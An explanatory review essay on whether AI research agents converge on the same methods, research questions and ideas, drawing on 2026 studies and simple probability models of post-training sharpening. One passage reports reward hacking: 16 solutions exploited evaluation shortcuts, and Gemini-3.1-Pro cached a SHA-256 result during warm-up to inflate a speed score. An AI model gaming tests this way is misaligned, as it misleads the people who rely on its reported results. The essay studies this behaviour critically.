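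Yang and colleagues also report that 96.8 percent of the solutions fell inside the design space derived from human methods. This figure is less informative than it sounds, because a choice that no person had made still counted as inside the space if it fitted an existing module. The 73.7 percent figure avoids that problem but has no human benchmark. People also build on one another's work, so measuring the distance from each published method to its nearest published neighbor would show whether the agents were unusually close.

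MLEvolve was the exception, with only 16.4 percent of its solutions within one module of a human method and 57.2 percent differing in at least three modules. Among the other five agents, the share within one module ranged from 68.1 to 98.8 percent. MLEvolve and Codex both ran on GPT-5.5, so the model alone cannot account for the difference. MLEvolve's lack of web access is unlikely to be the reason, since the other agents hardly used theirs. Something else in the harness must have led the model away from familiar designs.

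The unfamiliar designs brought no clear benefit. Without the folder of papers, MLEvolve and Codex both had an average rank of 10 among 13 entries, which included the best human result. MLEvolve was better on three tasks and worse on the other three. It identified 92.4 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 82.3 percent for Codex, but its error on one forecasting task was 0.70, compared with 0.53 for Codex. With the papers available, MLEvolve fell to an average rank of 12, while Codex stayed close to 10. These results come from one harness with one model, so they don't show that distance from human work is harmful in general.

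The most successful runs mostly stayed close to human designs. Ten of the 72 runs matched or beat the best human result, eight of them on one task about recognising emotions in text. Eight of the ten used a method that differed from a human one by at most two modules, and the best method in every one of them was an ensemble, which combines several models' predictions. None of the 23 solutions outside the design space ranked in the top quarter for its task.

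In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for new ideas on a wider range of problems. They had seven models attempt each of 36 tasks three times. The tasks included training models, speeding up programs and writing code for graphics chips. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.1-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, all working in the Claude Code harness. The researchers kept the best of the three solutions for each model and task, which gave them 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these into eight categories using the code changes and the agents' notes, and the researchers then checked by hand every solution it labelled novel.

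Only three of the 252 solutions kept that label. GLM-5.2 built a circuit for comparing numbers that needs no spare bits. Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things in the picture were moving. LongCat-2.0 found a small set of bits in a network's normalisation layers that is a chokepoint for the whole network. All three agents used familiar components but looked at the problem in a new way. By contrast, 111 solutions added several known techniques to a standard approach.

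Another 16 solutions exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, and GPT-5.5 produced half of them. In a separate experiment in the same study, for example, Gemini-3.1-Pro was asked to speed up the calculation of SHA-256, a kind of digital fingerprint. It calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored result when the timed test began, which raised its score without making the calculation faster. When a score is the only goal, an unusual solution is more likely to be such a shortcut than a new method, at least on these tasks.

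The count of three is probably an undercount. The manual check could remove false claims of novelty but could not recover new ideas that the classifier had missed. Choosing the best of three runs by score also leaves out any original attempt that performed poorly. And a lack of novelty is only indirect evidence of convergence, because two agents can each combine known techniques without sharing any. Li and colleagues show that the best solutions rarely go beyond established methods, but not that separate runs choose the same ones.

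### When there is no score to maximise

Unlike the earlier tasks, the one Alizadeh and colleagues gave to Claude Code and Codex had no number to improve. The agents had to investigate whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and they could choose the countries, survey years, controls and type of regression. In the first version of the paper, the researchers concluded that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code, with about three times as many statistical models per run, exceeded it.

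The latest version, retitled *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, reaches a different conclusion. It finds that a single agent run is more varied than a single human team's work, but that repeated runs of the same agent are collectively less varied than the teams.

The two conclusions are compatible because the number of statistical models in a run doesn't measure how much the runs differ from each other. If 20 runs all estimated the same 18 models, each run would look about as varied as a human team, but only 18 of the 360 models they produced would be distinct. If 20 teams each estimated a single model that no other team used, each team would look narrow, but the group would cover 20 different models.

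Much of the variety within runs also came from the assignment. The instructions required agents to use all six survey questions about social policy and two measures of immigration, which means 12 statistical models if each question is analysed separately. The agents were also asked for sensitivity analyses (extra checks under different assumptions) and told that they were taking part in a study of how analysts' choices lead to different results. An agent that follows these instructions will run many analyses even if it has a fixed idea of how to do each one.

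The individual choices show where the agents were more uniform than people. In the first version of the study, 95 percent of Codex runs used ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a straight-line relationship, at least once. None used logit, a regression for outcomes with two possible values. The shares of all statistical models that made certain choices were as follows (the figures for agents are approximate, because a program extracted them from the code):

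| Choice | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 8% | 84% | 60% |
| Logit | 62% | 0% | 18% |
| Multilevel model, with people grouped by country or year | 52% | 0% | 8% |
| National income per person as a control | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| At least three Eastern European countries | 28% | 4% | 9% |

Codex had some reason to prefer least squares. The survey answers had several levels, and people had often reduced them to two before using logit. The instructions also called for effects in standard-deviation units, which are easy to get from a straight-line fit. They mentioned logit as a method participants already knew, but none of the 359 statistical models Codex ran across the 20 runs used it.

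Claude Code varied more. Seventy percent of its runs used least squares and 70 percent used logit, so at least 40 percent used both. But its choice of countries varied less than the human teams' did. Half its runs at some point used the same 13 countries as the original study, compared with a quarter of the teams.

The two agents also left out many of the same choices. Thirty-two choices appeared in the human teams' statistical models but never in those of either agent, including the use of data from Hungary, Latvia, Slovenia, Poland, Croatia and Russia. Only four choices were common in both agents' work and rare in people's. Overall, each agent's models were more similar to the other agent's than to the human teams', although different companies had built the agents. A typical pair of models from Claude Code and Codex had a Jaccard similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for Codex and the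 human teams and 0.38 for Claude Code and the human teams.

Different methods did not guarantee independent conclusions, either. Under neutral instructions, 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The number of supporting Claude Code runs rose to 18, although the estimates hardly changed. The number of supporting Codex runs rose only from 3 to 5. Counting the 18 Claude Code verdicts as separate confirmations would therefore be misleading, regardless of how many regressions the agents ran.

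A larger experiment also found differences between runs. Ciprian, in *150 Claude Code Agents Got the Same Data. They Produced Different Results*, describes a study by Gao and Xiao in which 150 Claude Code agents received the same data, hypotheses and instructions. Their results differed substantially because they made different but reasonable choices of method. The study repeats one by Menkveld and colleagues in which 164 human teams also reached different results from a single financial dataset. But a spread of results does not show that the agents' methods were as varied as people's, since a few influential choices can produce a wide spread.

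### What could reconcile the results

Scoring probably explains part of the contrast. In the Quran task, a program that aligned text well would have outscored one that didn't, which pushed every run in the same direction. The immigration study had no such score, and an analyst could defend using either logit or least squares. But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Codex avoided logit in all 20 runs without it. Garikaparthi and colleagues also observed that, on scored tasks, agents settled on an approach early in a run, when they had little evidence about which one would score best.

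The number of choices also matters, because the same habit can look like strong convergence over a few choices and like endless variety over many. Suppose an agent has two options at each choice and picks its usual one 90 percent of the time. Two runs then agree on any one choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If the choices are independent, two runs agree on all four choices in a four-choice method with probability 0.82⁴, or 45 percent. With 174 choices, the number in the immigration study, the probability is about one in a quadrillion.

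For this reason, one of the findings in favour of diversity is weak evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues compared about 857,000 pairs of statistical models, each drawn from two different groups among the human teams, Claude Code and Codex. No pair matched on all 174 choices. Exact matches would be rare even between analysts with very similar habits, although the choices are not independent, since a decision about one country often determines several other choices. The average similarity and the figures for single choices are more informative.

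The level of description has a similar effect. Garikaparthi and colleagues compared central ideas and found that more than 20 continual-learning runs had the same one. If they had recorded every detail, as the immigration study did, ELoRA and CoSiLoRA would have differed in how they calculate importance, and no doubt in much else. A label as broad as "regression on survey data" would make nearly all the agents and human teams in the immigration study look alike. Yang and colleagues' modules fall between these two levels of detail.

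Researchers could test these explanations by scoring answers to the immigration question, for example on how well they predict the responses of survey respondents the agents have not seen, and checking whether the runs become more alike. They could also describe one set of runs at all three levels, as central ideas, modules and detailed decisions. Either test would need several human attempts at the same task. Among the studies with numerical results here, only the immigration study includes them, so the evidence that agents repeat familiar methods is much stronger than the evidence that they do so more than people would.

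## Do agents choose the same research questions?

Agents that choose their own research questions still overlap, although they have far more options than agents that choose only a method. In *Many agents, few projects* (2026), the research group Averroes Labs had 120 agents each choose a project in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports that the agents overlapped as much as a group divided evenly among about 60 projects would. A weighted random draw reduced the overlap, raising that figure to about 890.

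### What 60 and 890 projects mean

The second figure, 890, fits the inverse of the chance that two different agents' projects match. It can't be a count of different projects or an effective number calculated directly from the agents' shares, because neither can exceed the number of agents, which is 120. The 120 agents form 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 pairs, so an effective number of 60 implies about 119 matching pairs, and 890 implies about 8.

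If each agent had picked independently from 60 equally popular projects, about 86 percent of the agents would share a project with at least one other, and the group would cover about 52 projects. With 890 equally popular projects, about 13 percent would share, and the group would cover about 112. A fifteenfold rise in the effective number of projects therefore only doubles the number that agents work on.

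Other patterns of choices would give the same score. If 16 agents chose one project and the other 104 each chose their own, there would be 120 matching pairs but 105 different projects, so the draw could add little variety. The figure of 890 is imprecise because it rests on only 8 matching pairs. Four more would have lowered it to 595, and four fewer would have raised it to 1,785. But a few chance matches could not explain the difference between 119 pairs and 8.

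Older models also repeated research ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) uses as a case study an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, in which only about 200 of 4,000 generated ideas were unique.

### The weighted random draw

In this method, the agent divides a broad field into 5 to 10 distinct options and lists two or three concrete projects under each. In AI safety, the options might include studying the inner workings of models, testing models for dangerous abilities and monitoring agents at work. The agent then weights each option by how much promising work it contains, judging by the example projects rather than by how important the area sounds. A line of code draws one option at random according to the weights. The agent divides that option into narrower ones and repeats the procedure until it has drawn a single question that a first experiment could test.

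The draw has to happen in code because models are poor at choosing at random on their own. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, forty copies of one Claude model all picked 37 when asked for a number from 1 to 100. Averroes Labs also advises agents against lowering an option's weight because it seems crowded. This is sensible, since agents that all avoided the most obvious option would probably converge on the next most obvious one.

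A simple case shows why several rounds spread agents so widely. Suppose all the agents write the same list with the same weights. The chance that two of them draw the same option is then the sum of the squared weights. With five options weighted 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, this is 0.225. If every round has the same weights, two agents make the same choice three times in a row with probability 0.225³, or 0.011, which corresponds to an effective number of 88. Ten equally weighted options in each of three rounds would give an effective number of 1,000. Agents that write different lists will spread further. The result depends heavily on how many options the agents list and how many rounds they need.

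Agents that listed options and then picked their favourite did not make clearly more varied choices than agents with no help. This suggests that the agents can think of different projects but rank them in much the same way. Drawing at random from the list avoids the shared ranking, but it can't lead to a project that no agent listed.

Averroes Labs could not measure how much the draw lowers project quality, but a rough calculation gives an idea of how large a drop would cancel its benefit. In the equal-popularity example, 120 agents cover 52 projects without the draw and 112 with it. If a second agent on the same project added nothing, the draw would be worthwhile as long as the average drawn project was worth more than 46 percent of the average favourite. Duplicates have some value as replications, so the real threshold is higher. The case for a draw is much weaker in small groups. Three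 agents choosing from 60 equally popular projects have only a 5 percent chance of any overlap, so a draw would make them give up their first choices for almost no gain.

### Getting agents to use it

Someone who runs all the agents can put the method in their instructions or assign each one a direction, as Anthropic did in one experiment. Agents that belong to different people are harder to coordinate, so Averroes Labs described the method in a letter, posted as a web page, to agents that search for advice on choosing a project. Fantl describes tests of about 50 versions of the letter on roughly 5,300 agents running on six Claude and GPT models. The testers inserted a link to the letter into each agent's search results and recorded whether the agent opened it and carried out the draw.

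The letter's title mattered most. Only 4 of 20 GPT-6 Astra agents drew their project at random in code when the title was an instruction to do so. When the same text had a title offering help with choosing a good project "when many agents are picking at the same time", 15 of 16 did. Orders worked badly, and OpenAI's agents often objected that a web page had no authority over their task. Adding a request to pass the letter on to colleagues roughly halved the number of Claude Opus agents that used it, from 56 of 105 to 29 of 105.

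Many agents also ignored advice for agents unless something reminded them that they were agents. When the testers told OpenAI's agents to look for advice for AI agents, 10 of 16 carried out the draw, but none of the 16 told to look for general research advice did. Only 1 of 28 agents used the method after reading a report of the original study, compared with 26 of 28 when the report linked to the letter.

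The letter is unlikely to make agents' projects much more varied unless their operators help. Agents doing a literature review, a more natural way to begin a project, seldom acted on it. None of 221 OpenAI agents opened the letter during such a review, and 18 of 70 Opus agents carried out the draw. The testers chose the best version of the letter from about 50 using small groups, so its results will tend to overstate how well it works. The tests also measured only whether agents followed the procedure, not whether their projects became more varied.

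### Proposals that start from the same papers

Tang and Yang examined research proposals on a much larger scale, in 12 fields from medicine to sociology. They gave each agent the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for a new research idea. The latest version of their study covers 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, written by five models in five harnesses. The simplest harness made a single request to the model. The other four could search for more papers, and had the model criticise and revise its idea (AIScientist), plan in stages (ResearchAgent), act out a discussion between a postdoc and a PhD student (Agent Laboratory), or hold a tournament between competing hypotheses (Co-Scientist).

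Tang and Yang measured breadth as the average cosine distance between ideas in the same research area, and compared it with the breadth of the starting papers. They also measured how far each idea was from the centre of its five starting papers, and compared this with the distance for later papers that cited at least one of the five.

| Source of ideas | Breadth | Distance from starting papers |
|---|---|---|
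| Single request | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AIScientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| All agents | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |

The agents' ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than those in the human papers, and narrower in every field except mathematics. They also stayed closer to their starting points.

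The agents mostly kept the research questions from their starting papers. Only 10.5 percent of the ideas had a research question that was missing from the five papers, while 90.4 percent had a new method. In one example, all five harnesses used the model Gemma 4 with papers about how to use information from distant parts of a network of linked items. The resulting proposals, PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN, all addressed that same problem. Four used random walks and four used polynomial techniques, both of which appear in the starting papers. A method counted as new if the five papers lacked it, even if it was standard elsewhere, so the 90.4 percent figure does not conflict with the evidence that agents favour familiar methods.

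The gap is hard to interpret, partly because about 99 percent of the runs used open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote ideas only for a sample of papers from 2022. But small models probably don't explain the narrow range, because GPT-5.4's ideas were narrower still, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers.

Shared starting papers can account for only a small part of the 0.045 gap in breadth. About 20 ideas came from each set of five papers, but each research area had dozens of sets, so only one or two in every hundred pairs of ideas came from the same set. Even if the two ideas in each of those pairs had been identical, leaving those pairs out would raise the breadth by only about 0.01.

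Combining papers could have a less obvious but more important effect. An idea that combines five papers will tend to fall somewhere between them, so a set of such ideas is less spread out than the papers themselves. People who wrote proposals from the same five abstracts might show the same effect, but the human authors in this study weren't asked to do that.

The distance comparison has a similar weakness. A later paper needed to cite only one of the five papers, perhaps just for a dataset, whereas the agents had to build on all five. With this design, we would expect a greater distance for the human papers even if people and agents were equally adventurous.

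Ideas that were further from the starting papers were also not more varied. Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from those papers but the most similar to each other. It was instructed to propose something "unlike anything seen before", but also to write a plan that specified which machine-learning models to use, whatever the field. The second instruction may well have made its proposals in sociology and chemistry less like their source papers and more like each other.

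Different starting points help agents choose different research questions, at least across fields. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial in which Claude Haiku suggested one research direction to each of 24 researchers, based on a short biography and their publication titles. The suggestions fell into 22 distinct groups. Each of the two repeated ideas went to a pair of researchers in the same subfield, and both concerned uncertainty in the analysis of medical images. There were eight researchers in each of three subfields, so 2 of the 84 possible pairs within a subfield matched. Two matches are too few for a reliable rate, but much of the variety in the full group probably came from the researchers' different specialities.

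Xu and colleagues then generated several candidate directions for each of 95 researchers and chose among them as a group. Their program picks one direction at a time, maximising

A − λρ,

where A is a model's rating of how well the direction suits the researcher, ρ is its similarity to the closest direction already chosen, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Compared with giving everyone their best-rated direction, this reduced the average similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608, and it kept 99.9 percent of the suitability score. If the ratings are sound, avoiding duplicates can be very cheap when each researcher has several good options. But a model supplied the ratings, and nobody carried out the projects.

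### Hypotheses for the same puzzle

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better-matched comparison. The researchers extracted the puzzle, some background and the authors' own hypotheses from each of a set of preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. The researchers invited the preprints' authors to rate the models' hypotheses. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied usable ratings.

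The 19 ordinary chat models clustered in a narrow range. The seven reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ranged more widely, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between their diversity and that of the human authors. This is the strongest evidence here against the view that language models inevitably propose a narrower set of ideas than people do. However, the models were given the puzzle, so they were choosing a possible answer rather than a problem to study. Each puzzle also had hypotheses from only one group of authors, so the result does not show that seven reasoning models vary as much as seven separate research teams would.

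Even the more varied models rarely proposed a substantive null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug makes no difference to a disease. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, none of the 26 models did. Giving the models more of the paper, or access to web search, did not close the gap. A group of agents could therefore score well on average distance and still omit a whole kind of question.

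### A society of agents

The preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories. Maier (2026) describes the preprint in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, the agents wrote 936 studies with code and data. About two thirds used Claude models. The agents shared a preprint server, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. Their human operators set the research topics, so the agents could choose questions only within those topics.

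The largest thread was continual learning. This was also the subject on which Garikaparthi and colleagues' agents kept combining adapters with a penalty on changing important weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies in this thread with 166 human papers accepted by major conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies. Seventy-six percent of the human papers included a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11 percent of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built, and proposed no solution.

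Part of this difference comes from selection, because conferences reject most work that offers nothing new, while the weaker agent studies had not been filtered out. In a second comparison, with 202 human preprints from the same months, the agents' papers scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale. However, two Gemini models gave those scores, and AI judges may favour AI-written work. When Bao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate hypotheses for novelty, it gave the models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the human authors' 4.36. None of the scientists' ratings supported that preference. The true gap probably lies between those found in the two comparisons.

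The two comparisons show that the agents favoured one kind of question, but they don't measure convergence directly, because 125 studies can each diagnose a different problem. This is looser agreement than the matching projects at Averroes Labs. The agents could also read one another's work, so they may not have chosen any overlapping questions independently.

### Crowding among human researchers

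Computer scientists were also crowding onto the same subjects before research agents existed. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measures how unequally attention was divided among keywords in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, using the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract. The measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when every keyword gets the same attention and approaches 1 when a single keyword gets nearly all of it. It was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, to 0.33 in 2025.

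AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40 percent to over 55 percent in the same period, so the chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI rose from 16 percent to about 30 percent. Lu and colleagues also followed researchers whose main subfield changed from one active year to the next. Of 918,862 such moves, 53.81 percent were into AI. At most the remaining 46.19 percent were out of AI, so moves into the field outnumbered moves out by at least 70,000.

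Lu and colleagues also argue that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one must come from, but the evidence for this is weaker. They count a noun as an idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, but, as Popular AI points out in *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026), researchers can develop new methods using familiar words. Computing power and investment also grew quickly after 2017, so Lu and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the transformer. These limitations don't undermine the simpler finding that attention became more concentrated.

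That finding is not a benchmark for agents, because a Gini coefficient for keywords can't be converted into the chance that two people choose the same project, and "AI" covers thousands of separate questions. Averroes Labs tells agents that people choose a far wider range of projects than agents do, which is plausible, since researchers differ in training, equipment and funding. A fair comparison would require asking 120 human safety researchers to propose a project under the same instructions and labeling the answers the same way.

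The causes of crowding probably differ as well. Computer scientists can see which approaches are succeeding and can advance their careers by adopting them. Agents that choose alone can't see what others choose, and they overlap because they rank the options similarly. Both causes can operate when people select from what models propose. When deciding whether to pursue a hypothesis, the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey gave its probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own earlier work. The preference for probable hypotheses pushes researchers towards the same safe ideas. The preference for familiar ones may narrow individual careers without making researchers more alike, because each researcher's earlier work is different.

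## Why does one model keep proposing the same few ideas?

Isolated agents built on the same model rank their options in much the same way, and that ranking starts with the text the model was trained on. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first phase of training, the model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Over many passages, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 60 percent of the write-ups of some kind of problem use boosted trees, a well-trained model will propose boosted trees about 60 percent of the time.

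This makes common methods the most likely proposals, but the model would still propose something else in 40 percent of runs. Post-training, the later phase that uses human ratings or automatic rewards, narrows the choice further.

### How post-training sharpens a preference

In the usual method, people compare answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give each answer y a reward r(y). Training then looks for new probabilities π that maximise

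E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ stands for the original probabilities, and KL measures how far the new ones have moved from them. The number β sets the price of moving. Now define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. The tuned model is therefore proportional to the original model times exp(r/β).

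Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add one assumption, that raters like familiar text for its own sake. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y),

where r_true is the real merit of the answer and α is the strength of the taste for familiarity. Since exp((α/β) log π₀) is just π₀ raised to the power α/β, the tuned model becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

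Whenever α is positive, the original probabilities are raised to a power above one. Suppose three methods are equally good and α equals β, which gives a power of two:

| Method | Original probability | Squared | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 60% | 0.36 | 78% |
| Neural network | 30% | 0.09 | 20% |
| Nearest neighbours | 10% | 0.01 | 2% |

Sharpening raises the chance that two separate runs choose the same method from 46 to 65 percent. It affects the rare method, nearest neighbours, most. Before sharpening, it takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing nearest neighbours at least once. Afterward, it takes 137.

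A rare method can also be better than the common one and still be proposed less often. The true reward for nearest neighbours must exceed that for boosted trees by β ln 6 under the original probabilities, and by twice as much, β ln 36, under the squared ones, before the model proposes the two equally often.

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The more predictable answer in a pair tended to get a higher score for helpfulness, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which model was used to measure predictability. This is good evidence that α is positive, but it doesn't give the power for any real model, which also depends on β. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. And because the raters were judging chatbot answers,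 their preference for familiar wording may not extend to familiar algorithms.

Rater bias is probably not the only cause of low variety, even in ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the poems from one family of open models, Tulu 3, were at each stage of training. The original model scored 45.4 percent. The score fell to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and to 10.8 percent after training on preferences. About half of the original variety was therefore lost before any preference ratings were used. Imitation does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it is too high or too low.

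### How much do models repeat themselves?

The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected real requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description, and had more than 70 models each answer 100 of these requests 50 times. They compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

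Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary, so even if their ideas differ, they will be more similar than answers to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that respond to the same request with clearly different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

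The most quoted example is metaphors about time, which Jiang and colleagues reported fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors directly, without embeddings, and found that one dominated. In 43 of the original models, 90 percent of answers used the river, only 3 percent used weaving, and the rest were spread over many rarer metaphors. Sharpening should produce this pattern. The rarer metaphors matter for the remedies because they show that the alternatives are still in the model. But nobody has collected matched human answers for comparison, and people might also favour the river, since they have been likening time to one since Heraclitus.

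### Rewarding ideas by their measured results

A research idea can be tested, so its reward need not depend on anyone's taste. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes an idea in plain language, has a model write the code, runs the experiment and returns the score. They then used those scores to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas, with a score of zero for any idea whose code failed. One task was to improve a method for teaching a small model mathematics, starting from 48.0 percent accuracy. The other was to make a small language model learn faster.

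The average idea improved during training. On the mathematics task, mean accuracy rose from 25.3 to 34.3 percent over 40 rounds, which is still below the starting method's accuracy because failures and harmful ideas pull the mean down. On both tasks, the performance of the best idea in each round went up and down without a trend.

The model's ideas became much less varied during training. On the second task, it wrote 128 ideas per round. In the first round, 51 of them used one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalisation layer for another or averaging the network's weights over the course of training. By round 68, 119 did. The model's written reasoning also became much shorter. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning failed more often, and they suggest that training discouraged long reasoning because it led to complicated ideas that didn't run.

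Training on measured rewards can make a model repeat the same few ideas even without rater bias. It raises the average score, while a researcher wants the highest one. Suppose an idea reaches 69 percent accuracy when it works but crashes half the time, scoring zero. It averages 34.5 percent, so training favors a harmless tweak that gives 49 percent every time. Measured rewards thus replace the preference for familiar text with a preference for whatever runs reliably, which will often be the familiar method anyway.

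The same system did find strong ideas when Si and colleagues did not change the model's weights. Instead, they showed the model earlier ideas with their scores and prompted it for a mix of variants on the successful ones and completely new ideas. With Claude-4.5-Sonnet, this search raised accuracy on the mathematics task to 69.4 percent, slightly above the 68.8 percent achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. Claude-4.5-Sonnet is a much stronger model than Qwen3-30B, though, so the comparison doesn't show that searching is better than training. The evidence for the collapse comes from only one model and two tasks.

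### Why a hundred samples are not a hundred people

People also have favourite methods, but a group of people still proposes a wider range of ideas than one model does across many sessions. Deng and colleagues attribute this to knowledge partitioning, which means that each person knows a small and unusual part of what everyone knows together. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might think of an app that plans hikes around the migration season, and a programmer who dislikes exercise might turn workouts into a game. A model has learned from the writings of both, but every session draws on the same combined knowledge.

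Pooling alone can't explain the difference. Suppose 60 percent of engineers know boosted trees best, 30 percent neural networks and 10 percent nearest neighbours, and each always uses the method they know best. A group of them will split 60, 30 and 10, and so will many samples from a model that faithfully reproduces their combined output. The difference appears when the model's probabilities are sharpened, which makes its likely choices even more likely. The engineers vary as a group even though each always uses one method, but copies of one model share the same preferences, so sharpening pushes them all toward the same method. If the model always took its most likely option, every copy would choose boosted trees.

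The gap between people and models seems to be widening. Deng and colleagues took the first idea from each of ten sessions and counted the distinct categories of field, need and form. On average, ten people covered 14.3 categories, ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7, and ten sessions of the newer gpt-5.6-sol covered 4.2. Each idea has one field, one need and one form, so the lowest possible count is 3, and the newer model's first ideas were close to being ten versions of one product. Deng and colleagues suggest that recent post-training, with its emphasis on reliability, may be responsible, but they did not test this.

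### Why asking for a random choice fails

Telling the model to pick a method at random may not help, because language models are poor at making random choices. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models by asking each for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 standard distributions. When every number came from a separate request, 10 of the models matched none of the distributions, and the other matched one. The same problem appears in ordinary writing. When Llama-3.3 was told to describe people in coats, with seven colours equally likely, it made 96 percent of the coats green.

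The software that runs a model uses random numbers only to draw the next token according to the model's own probabilities. To choose fairly among the numbers from 1 to 100, the model would have to give each one a probability of exactly 1 percent, and neither phase of training pushes it towards that. Models can describe a fair choice without being able to make one, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states. The model in that study answered 42 in 78 percent of requests. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent.

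Excluding the favourite only moved the agreement to the runner-up. In Zhao and colleagues' study, models did somewhat better when they produced all 1,000 numbers in one answer, where each number could depend on the earlier ones. Separate agents have no record of one another's choices.

Some researchers have the model write a random-looking string and derive its choice from the string. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these strings contain repeated patterns, which bias the result. A research agent can avoid the problem by using code to make the random choice, as in the weighted random draw.

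### Raising the temperature

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before each token is drawn. At temperature T, an option with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). In the example with three methods, a temperature of 2 would undo the squaring and restore the probabilities to 60, 30 and 10 percent.

But temperature applies to each token separately, including the tokens of the code. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens, and at each one the model assigns 99.99 percent probability to a correct token and the rest to a single wrong one. At temperature 1, the program is correct about 90 percent of the time. At temperature 2, the odds at each token fall from 9,999 to 1 to about 100 to 1, and the program is correct about once in 21,000 attempts. A harness could avoid most of these errors by using a high temperature for the plan and a low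 one for the code.

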